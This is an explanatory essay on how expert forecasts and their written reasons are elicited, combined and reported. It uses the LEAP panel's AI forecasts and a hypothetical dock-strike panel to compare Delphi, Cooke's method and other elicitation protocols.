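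The calculation can also be done in reverse, starting from an expert's answer. For an expert who answered 23 percent, the table shows what chance of rapid progress they would have had in mind, depending on how they expected the panel to vote.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is not | Chance of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
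| 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its white paper, *Introducing LEAP*, after an exchange with titotal. The paper now describes the 23 percent as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute also defended the design, arguing that a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if somebody decides whether it happened, and that a panel vote settles this. Asking what other panellists will say also gets useful information from someone who would call any outcome rapid. The institute added that the mistake did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point about one question out of 18.

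The correction to the report doesn't fix answers from people who misread the question. One superforecaster admitted to misreading it, and others probably did too, because the text ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat at the end what forecasters were supposed to estimate. The 23 percent therefore likely mixes vote shares and probabilities. titotal proposes asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that the organisers can score.

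The rationales could help correct the old data. Someone who writes "about a quarter of us will say so" has answered a different question from someone who writes "I give it one chance in four", and the institute could count how many people gave each kind of answer.

Panellists' comments also show that they disagree about how capable AI already is. The reader who first noticed the mistake thought even the slow scenario very unlikely by 2030, partly because it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. Some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Two such people could agree about how fast AI will improve and still choose different scenarios.

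### When will the panel agree that AGI exists?

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, again used a question that the panel's own opinion would resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts of whether more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

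The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of such agreement. If it happens, the median expert saw a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a middle date of 2047.

The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI, but that date assumes the panel will agree before 2100. Without this assumption, the chance of AGI is 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. It passes 50 percent between those years, perhaps around 2057. This calculation is approximate because it treats the median answers as if they all came from one person.

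The range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure the typical expert is. It does not show how much the experts disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues separate these two things with a standard formula:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

Suppose two experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10 percent and the other 26 percent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average is 18 percent. The total variance is 89, of which 25 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 64, or 72 percent, comes from their disagreement. Two experts who both expected 18 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, would produce the same average and about the same total variance without disagreeing. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement accounted for 51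 percent of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49 percent.

Experts who all say 2050 may be making different assumptions, for example about how long the research will take, how much capable systems will cost to run, or how long the panel will take to admit that those systems qualify.

### Opposite conclusions from the same event

In the ninth wave, a month later, experts forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034.

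Both sides cited voluntary restraint by AI companies, such as Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. People who expected an early restriction took this as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act, while those who expected a late one argued that governments will not need to act if companies hold back dangerous models themselves. More news of the same kind would therefore push the two groups further apart.

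On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Under the survey's wording, this did not count as a restriction on safety grounds because Anthropic had already released the models, though many readers would call it one.

The same wave included questions about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15 percent from any cause and 10 percent from AI, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Those who attributed more of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered dangers other than AI to be substantial risks in their own right.

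Some of the disagreement between experts is about what to call things. Suppose two experts both expect a war in which armies use AI to choose targets. If one counts it as an AI catastrophe and the other counts it only as a war, their probabilities of an AI catastrophe will differ even though they expect the same event.

The reverse happened in the fourth wave, in late 2025, when panellists gave similar numbers for different reasons. The median expert expected newcomers with up to a year's experience to make up about 7 percent of hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, compared with 15 percent in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panellists blamed AI for the low figure and others blamed the wider economy. If the economy recovered, only the second group would have reason to raise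 their forecasts.

### From the rationale to the summary

Few people will read thousands of rationales, so most rely on a summary. In February 2026 a dispute began over how the institute had summarised LEAP's fifth wave. One question in that wave was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group".

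Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of those who gave early dates had criticised the test. ForecastBench compares new AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024 on different questions. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial data, which suit machines. Because the institute tests several systems every two weeks, one panellist wrote, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

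That last argument is easy to check. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. Systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together, so the true chance would be lower, but it grows with every round of testing. A panellist could accept this argument and predict an early date while still having a low opinion of AI forecasters.

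Good Judgment was right that "bullish" describes such a person poorly. But its own account is also selective. It does not say how many superforecasters reasoned this way, and it quotes one who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI, which is an argument for a later date. The blog post had also mentioned that the milestone's significance was debated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how readers see the contest.

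Events then moved faster than any of the medians suggested. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity still falls short of outperforming superforecasters, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeated the complaint that the human baseline had not changed since 2024.

A contest against people who were still forecasting suggests that this complaint does not explain away the result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead, but their lead was far too small to rule out chance. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

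The Wave 5 dispute was about a single adjective, but every summary of rationales involves similar choices. A person or program must decide which remarks share a theme, and another might group them differently. The Wave 2 summary describes how common a reason was with words like "many", "several" and "a few", so a reader cannot tell whether "many" means 30 people or 100. Publishing counts, and how often two independent coders agreed, would make the summaries easier to check.

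Comparing high forecasts with low ones works well for finding out why people disagree, but it can miss people who chose the same middling number for opposite reasons. Classical Delphi has a similar gap because it asks people to explain their answers only if those answers fall outside the middle half.

Finally, some people write much more than others. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. A quarter of the experts' rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 47 percent of the superforecasters'. A median counts every panellist once, but a summary of the text will tend to give more space to those who wrote more, and their reasons may not be typical of the people who wrote one line.

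### Separating the pace of AI from its effects

Researchers can also look for the sources of disagreement by asking for more numbers. An expert's economic forecast, for example, depends on how fast they expect AI to improve and how they expect that to affect the economy. A 2026 study of AI's economic effects asked about both. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, and experts expected about 4 percent if AI progress was rapid. The study then measured how much of the variance in the forecasts came from the pace of AI progress and how much came from its effects at a given pace.

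An imaginary panel of four shows how such a split can work. All four expect 2 percent growth if AI progress is not rapid.

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| B | 20% | 7% | 3.0% |
| C | 60% | 3% | 2.6% |
| D | 60% | 7% | 5.0% |

The variance of the overall forecasts is 1.16. To isolate the pace of AI, the analyst gives everyone the average view of the consequences, 5 percent growth, and lets only the chance of rapid progress differ. The forecasts become 2.6 and 3.8 percent, with a variance of 0.36. To isolate the consequences, the analyst gives everyone a 40 percent chance of rapid progress. The forecasts become 2.4 and 4.0 percent, with a variance of 0.64. The remaining 0.16 arises because the two differences reinforce each other, as they do for expert D. This panel disagrees more about how AI will affect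 the economy than about how fast it will progress.

The study's medians suggest that the pace of AI progress has a limited effect on growth forecasts. If rapid progress means 4 percent growth and anything slower means about 2 percent, then an expert who raises the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 60 percent should raise the growth forecast by only 0.8 percentage points. Experts whose growth forecasts differ by much more than that probably disagree about the consequences of AI progress.

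The ninth wave of LEAP allows a similar exercise for AI catastrophe. The figures without a scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% |
| No scenario stated | 0.3% | 2% |

If one person had given all these answers and considered only the two scenarios, either column would imply that they put the chance of rapid progress at about one in four. The medians actually come from different people, and the panel also had a moderate scenario. Still, the figures are more consistent with one another than the answers were in the survey that followed the 2022 tournament.

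Such questions can reveal differences between experts who give the same overall probability. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it happens and 2 percent otherwise. Another gives it a 75 percent chance, with risks of 5 percent and 1 percent. Both arrive at an overall risk of 4 percent. If progress then turns out to be rapid, the first expert's estimate will rise to 10 percent and the second's only to 5 percent.

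This method is limited because researchers must choose the split in advance. It can show that experts disagree about the consequences of rapid progress, but not that some expect early accidents to bring in protective laws before a catastrophe can happen. Panellists in the ninth wave raised that point in their rationales. Organisers can turn a common argument like this into a numerical question for the next wave, and LEAP has used free-text answers this way to write later questions about the limitations of AI.

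### How LEAP compares with the structured methods

LEAP resembles a very slow Delphi study. Panellists answer separately, the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the group's numbers and a summary of the reasons, and later waves repeat some of the questions. The institute's 2023 project with sceptics and concerned experts was closer to IDEA, because the participants talked to one another and answered again. The institute published both sides' reasons.

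The first question LEAP repeated asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the average rating rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. But of the participants who answered both times, 15 percent raised their rating by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

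The published reasons may have influenced some respondents, but AI also improved a great deal in those nine months. As in many Delphi studies, no comparison group answered twice without seeing the feedback. The written reasons are the best available evidence of why people changed their ratings, particularly the 11 percent who lowered theirs while the average rose.

LEAP also has something like Cooke's seed questions, because some of its questions resolve within months. The early results show the experts underestimating AI again. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33 percent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours.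 Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked at 18 months of forecasts from several sources. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Turning this record into a fixed correction, for example by making every superforecaster's date earlier, would be risky. In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. By the eighth, they expected more on some questions. For example, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030. The superforecasters may have found better reasons, or they may have been reacting to having been wrong. Someone deciding how far to trust the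 new dates would need to compare the reasons they wrote in the early waves with those they wrote in the eighth.

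## What can a policymaker do with reasons that a probability does not allow?

Even a policymaker who fully trusts a panel's probability may need the panel's reasons to decide what to do. Suppose a transport ministry asks two panels how likely a dock strike is, and the strike would cost the economy 100 million dollars. Both panels put the chance at 10 percent, so the expected loss is 10 million. For 3 million, the ministry can provide mediators for the pay talks. The mediators would halve the risk of a strike over pay but do nothing to prevent one over the port's plan to automate its cranes.

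| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike over pay | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of a strike over automation | 1% | 9% |
| Total chance of a strike | 10% | 10% |
| Expected saving from mediators | 4.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Cost of mediators | 3 million | 3 million |

The ministry should fund mediators if the first panel is right, but doing so would waste most of the money if the second is right. Mediation is worth its price only if pay accounts for more than 6 of the 10 percentage points, and the total does not show whether it does.

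For some decisions, the overall probability is enough. A ministry deciding whether to stockpile goods needs to know how likely a strike is, but not what the dockers would be striking about. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, make a similar point about a firm choosing between investment programmes. When choosing, the firm can ignore the risk of a natural disaster that would ruin it under every programme. But if the programmes carry different risks of ruin, it needs a probability for each scenario.

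### Reasons without numbers

Suppose the first panel sends only prose: "A strike is unlikely, but if it happens it will probably be over pay." The ministry learns that mediators would address the main cause, but not whether the risk of a strike over pay is above 6 percent. If another panel has called a flood "unlikely" too, the ministry can't tell whether to spend the money on the port or on a flood barrier.

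Even experts in the same field disagree widely about what words like "likely" mean. In a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes how senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that an adviser would call "likely" varied by a factor of roughly 10,000. Some advisers called probabilities "likely" that others called "not likely".

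### Putting numbers on the causes

A panel can express much of its causal account in numbers, as in the table above. In a World Health Organization study of food-borne disease, 74 experts estimated how much of each disease reaches people through each kind of food in different parts of the world. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* reports that the study also tested the experts on questions with known answers. A food agency could use such estimates to decide whether to inspect poultry farms or wells without reading any explanation.

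Panels can also estimate the effect of each option directly. The 1975 collection *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications*, edited by Linstone and Turoff, describes a study by Richard Longhurst, a master's student at Cornell, on children born to low-income mothers in a depressed urban area. In the first round, experts ranked the conditions that a government programme might change. In the second, they estimated the results of several possible programmes, and expected some to cut the share of babies with low birth weight from 15 to 10 percent. An economist could use that figure in a cost-benefit calculation.

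Asking about each option is safer than asking only about causes, because removing one cause may strengthen another. Suppose a third of the pay strikes that mediators prevented were replaced by strikes over something else, because members were still angry. The saving under the first panel's figures would then fall from 4.5 million to 3 million, which only just covers the cost. The experts can allow for these replacement strikes if the ministry asks for the chance of a strike with mediators and without them.

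Experts who disagree about the underlying science can assign probabilities to the competing theories. Morgan cites 1994 work on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which health experts used a probability tree to judge how likely each of several biological theories was to be correct.

Experts give these probabilities only in answer to questions that somebody thought to ask. If an expert writes that the dockers are furious about a late bonus, the ministry can call the port and get the bonus paid, at almost no cost. Nobody would have asked the panel for the chance of a strike if the bonus were paid, because only that expert knew it was late. Written reasons are most useful for finding options like this and for checking whether the facts behind a probability are true.

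### Combining the experts or showing the range

The ministry still has two panels that disagree. If it averages their answers, pay accounts for 5 of the 10 points, a figure that neither panel believes. With that figure, mediators save 2.5 million, and the ministry should not hire them.

Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgements without combining them. When experts have very different models of how the world works, the combined answer may represent nobody's view. In this case, the ministry can see that one fact, the dockers' main grievance, would settle the choice. An average of 5 points would give it no reason to research that fact. If the ministry thinks each panel equally likely to be right, there is a 50 percent chance that the research would lead it to buy mediation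 worth 1.5 million dollars more than it costs, so it should be willing to pay up to 750,000 dollars for the research.

*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that analysts may do better to work through the decision separately under each expert's view, since large differences between experts can reflect different schools of thought.

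Morgan warns most strongly against combining experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model. Suppose the ministry's model multiplies the length of a strike by its daily cost. One expert expects a 20-day strike at a single terminal, costing 1 million a day. Another expects a 2-day strike at the whole port, costing 10 million a day. Both expect a loss of 20 million. An analyst who averages the lengths and the daily costs separately gets 11 days at 5.5 million a day, a loss of 60.5 million, which is about three times what either expert expects.

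The analyst can avoid this by running the model once for each expert and averaging the results, which answers Morgan's objection and still produces a combined figure. The rule is also too strict when the experts disagree about only one of the model's inputs. In that case, averaging their distributions for that input before running the model gives the same result as averaging the outputs afterwards.

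The best argument for combining the panels' answers is that somebody has to decide. If the ministry must choose today and trusts both panels equally, their average of 2.5 million is the right estimate of the saving and leads to the right choice. Officials who receive only a range will combine the answers in their heads, and may give too much weight to the longest or most emphatic explanation. Showing disagreement can also weaken support for a policy. According to *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people who believe that scientists disagree about climate change are less willing to support action against it. This is a better reason to explain what the experts disagree about than to hide a real disagreement.

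#### Should every expert count equally?

A display of the range also gives a careless expert as much space as a careful one. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, ask whether someone whose answers were overconfident and wide of the mark on the test questions should have as much influence as someone who was accurate and informative. They set four conditions for a scientific method of combining experts:

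- Reviewers can see all the data, including the experts' names and answers, and can reproduce the results.
- The analyst tests the experts' numbers against known facts.
- The method encourages experts to say what they really believe.
- Nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

Everyone has accepted the method in advance, so anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke some necessary condition. This protects a ministry from the suspicion that it picked the panel whose answer it wanted.

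A good score still does not show that an expert is right about pay or cranes, and Cooke and Goossens accept that the method has limits. They say that if nobody can find test questions that seem relevant, the analyst should give up on this kind of consensus and aim for something more modest, such as a survey of the field's opinions. Morgan similarly cautions that the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more one should ask whether anybody has the expertise to predict it. Strikes are a good example of such an outcome.

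An analyst following the guidance on earthquake risk at nuclear plants tries to survey the field by representing the range of views that informed specialists could defend, in roughly the proportions in which they hold them. Cooke and Goossens quote an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's recommendations. If one member of a panel of five is an outlier, the analyst might properly give that person a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, even while considering them as credible as the others. This is presumably because only about one specialist in a hundred holds that view.

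On the original port panel, the outlier is the expert who gave 60 percent and knows about the union halls. If that expert had a weight of 1/100 and the others shared the rest equally, the panel's average would fall from 21 to 12 percent. The new average might fairly represent what port specialists believe, but it would barely reflect what the outlier knows, which is the one piece of news that matters.

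A regulator can reply that it has to defend its decision to the whole field, and that a panel of five may include an eccentric by chance. The small weight is also easier to accept if readers can see what the outlier said and why. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a British review of guidance on structured expert elicitation, lists the 1997 earthquake guidelines among those that recommend publishing individual answers as well as combined ones. They also recommend discussion before and after the experts answer, and outside review.

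### Asking for the strongest opposing arguments

Mediation also raises the question of whether taxpayers should pay to resolve a private company's dispute, which no probability can settle. Murray Turoff designed the policy Delphi in 1969 for questions of this kind. He held that a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". Organizers of a policy Delphi therefore seek the strongest opposing views on what to do, whereas those running an ordinary Delphi usually sought agreement among specialists.

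Between ten and fifty people take part anonymously, usually before a smaller committee meets to draft the policy. The organisers try to collect every option, estimate its consequences, and find out who would accept it. Turoff assumed that decision-makers want the options and the evidence for each, rather than a group to decide for them. Some sponsors ask for a design that makes agreement less likely.

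This would help a ministry that had considered only mediators. An advocate for the dockers might propose retraining crane drivers, which would reduce the risk that the second panel considers more serious. But the procedure is not designed to establish which argument is true. If the cases for pay and automation as the problem were equally well argued, the ministry still would not know which was right.

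Turoff answers that experts can still estimate the effects of each option, and advocates can then argue about what to do with those estimates. This division is sensible, although Hanea and colleagues warn that facts and values often get mixed together in practice. The University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* describes researchers who would go further and keep experts from advising decision-makers directly, because giving such advice can make experts less impartial.

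The organisers also have a lot of power over what each side reads. McKiernan (2007), in *Delphi technique*, notes that a facilitator can manipulate a Delphi study by distributing opinions unevenly, and that client confidentiality often prevents outsiders from checking. A ministry could reduce this risk by asking each side to approve the summary of its own case.

### What the guidance asks for

Most official guidance tells organisers to collect reasons but says much less about publishing them. *Review of SEE guidelines* covers 16 sets of guidelines published between 1990 and 2018, in fields such as nuclear safety, insurance and ecology.

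| Recommendation | Number of guidelines, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Collect the experts' reasons | 7 explicitly, 8 by implication |
| Include the combined answer in the report | 10 |
| Include each expert's answer | 5 |
| Include the experts' reasons | 2 |
| Discuss how the results were used or what effect they had | 4 |
| Record how decision-makers used the judgements | 1 |

These figures may understate what organisers publish. The review classes Cooke's guidelines as leaving the report's contents to be decided case by case, but the large European and American study of nuclear accidents that used his method published every expert's written reasons. Cooke and Goossens highly recommend these reasons to readers who want to understand where the uncertainty comes from.

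The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) is for cases where data are too limited. It covers Cooke's method, a version of Delphi, and the Sheffield framework, in which experts answer alone and then agree on one distribution with a facilitator's help. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) describes training that the authority later commissioned.

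The European version of Delphi has a fixed number of rounds and ends with a calculation, so the panel does not have to agree. According to the British review, showing panellists one another's reasons is optional. The review lists this procedure among the guidelines that recommend reporting the combined answer, but not among those that recommend reporting individual answers or reasons.

Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) compare five procedures for eliciting expert judgments in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. In one application they describe, three melanoma specialists estimated how often the cancer would spread in a certain way. The specialists saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own, and the analysts averaged the results.

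| Procedure | How the group's answer is reached | What happens to the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield framework | Experts agree on it | The group discusses them |
| Modified Delphi | Repeated rounds, then agreement or a calculation | Organisers typically report them with the numbers |
| Cooke's method | Calculation, usually with performance weights | Organisers typically report them with the numbers |
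| IDEA | Calculation after discussion | The group discusses them or receives them as feedback |
| Medical Research Council protocol | Calculation, normally with equal weights | Organisers collect and record them |

The report inconsistently lists the collection of reasons as a strength of the IDEA protocol and the failure to collect them as a weakness. The first is correct, since the protocol's guide includes an instruction for experts to write down their reasons.

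Soares and colleagues suggest that agreement-seeking methods may suit rare diseases, where specialists can learn from one another, but may be a poor choice for an agency deciding which research to fund. Such an agency needs to know where experts disagree, which a panel working towards agreement may hide. They do not recommend one procedure for everyone, and say there is little or no empirical evidence for choosing one over another. Hanea and colleagues likewise knew of no adequately large experiment comparing the main protocols.

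### Do officials decide better when they have the reasons?

Governments use experts' numbers in serious decisions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe Cooke's method as a key decision-support procedure during the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which they date from 1995 to 2018. This shows that officials found the method usable, but not how much the written reasons contributed to their decisions.

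In other cases officials seem to have received little explanation. Soares and colleagues cite a study of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost. Twenty-three relied on experts' judgements in some form, for a total of 173 quantities. Only four of the appraisals gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire or a transcript. An assessor who doubted a figure in one of the others would have had trouble finding out why the expert gave it.

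Neither example compares officials who were given reasons with officials who were not. The experiments on readers described earlier compare people with and without reasons, but they mostly tested students and members of the public. They show that reasons can mislead as well as inform. Soares and colleagues call for research on whether the results of these procedures meet decision-makers' needs.

The two-panel problem would make a good test. Researchers could give some officials only the total probability, some the total with a paragraph of reasons, and some the total with a probability for each cause. They would count how often each group paid for measures worth their cost and rejected measures that were not. If the total alone led to the right choice half the time and reasons raised this to 65 percent, researchers would need about 170 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting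 the difference. A government with an internal forecasting platform could collect these decisions by asking a few dozen officials about several cases each, though it would need somewhat more of them because one official's answers tend to resemble one another.

The third group's results matter most for designing future reports. If officials did as well with a probability for each cause as with prose, organisers could routinely ask for those probabilities and keep the prose for people who want to check them.

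### What a report should publish

A report can be useful to a busy official and still let others check it. Most of what a reader needs from the port panel would fit in one table. Here the experts have discussed the union halls and answered again.

| Expert | First answer | Final answer | Reason for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | The union hires halls every autumn and never strikes |
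| B | 10% | 25% | The union has hired halls for a ballot |
| C | 10% | 30% | The halls, although talks continue |
| D | 20% | 40% | The halls, and the members are angry |
| E | 60% | 50% | The halls, but A says they are routine |
| Mean | 21% | 30% | |

The official can use the mean immediately, but it does not show that the individual answers range from 5 to 50 percent. If each reason is linked to an answer, the official can also see that B, C and D all raised their forecasts because of the same fact, which the ministry can check with a phone call. A general summary such as "several experts mentioned the halls" would not show this.

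If the news about the halls turns out to be false, the ministry could use the average of the first answers A, B, C and D gave before they heard it, 11 percent, while it asks the panel for new forecasts. Publishing both rounds also lets researchers check whether discussion made the panel more accurate, and shows how much of the final agreement existed at the start.

For a decision like the one about mediators, the table should also include each expert's probability for each cause, or for a strike with and without the measure. The exact wording of the question should appear next to the results, so nobody mistakes an expected share of votes for a probability, as happened with the AI survey.

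Publishing the experts' names is harder. Cooke and Goossens want reviewers to have access to names and answers, while the European Delphi guidance favours anonymous results to reduce bias. An organiser can list the panel's members separately from their answers, label the answers with letters, and give the key only to reviewers. On a small panel, colleagues may still recognise someone's argument, so the organiser should let experts check the wording before it is published.

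An expert whose view differs greatly from the others' may need more than one line to explain it. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses proposals for expert bodies to publish minority reports, or dissenting opinions like those of the US Supreme Court. Expert A could use a minority report to list the years in which the union hired halls and did not strike.

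The decision-maker should leave a record too. The one set of guidelines that recommends this comes from the insurance industry. The ministry would need only one sentence, saying that it funded mediators because it believed pay accounted for more than 6 of the 10 percentage points. If the dockers later strike over the cranes, future officials will know which judgement to re-examine.
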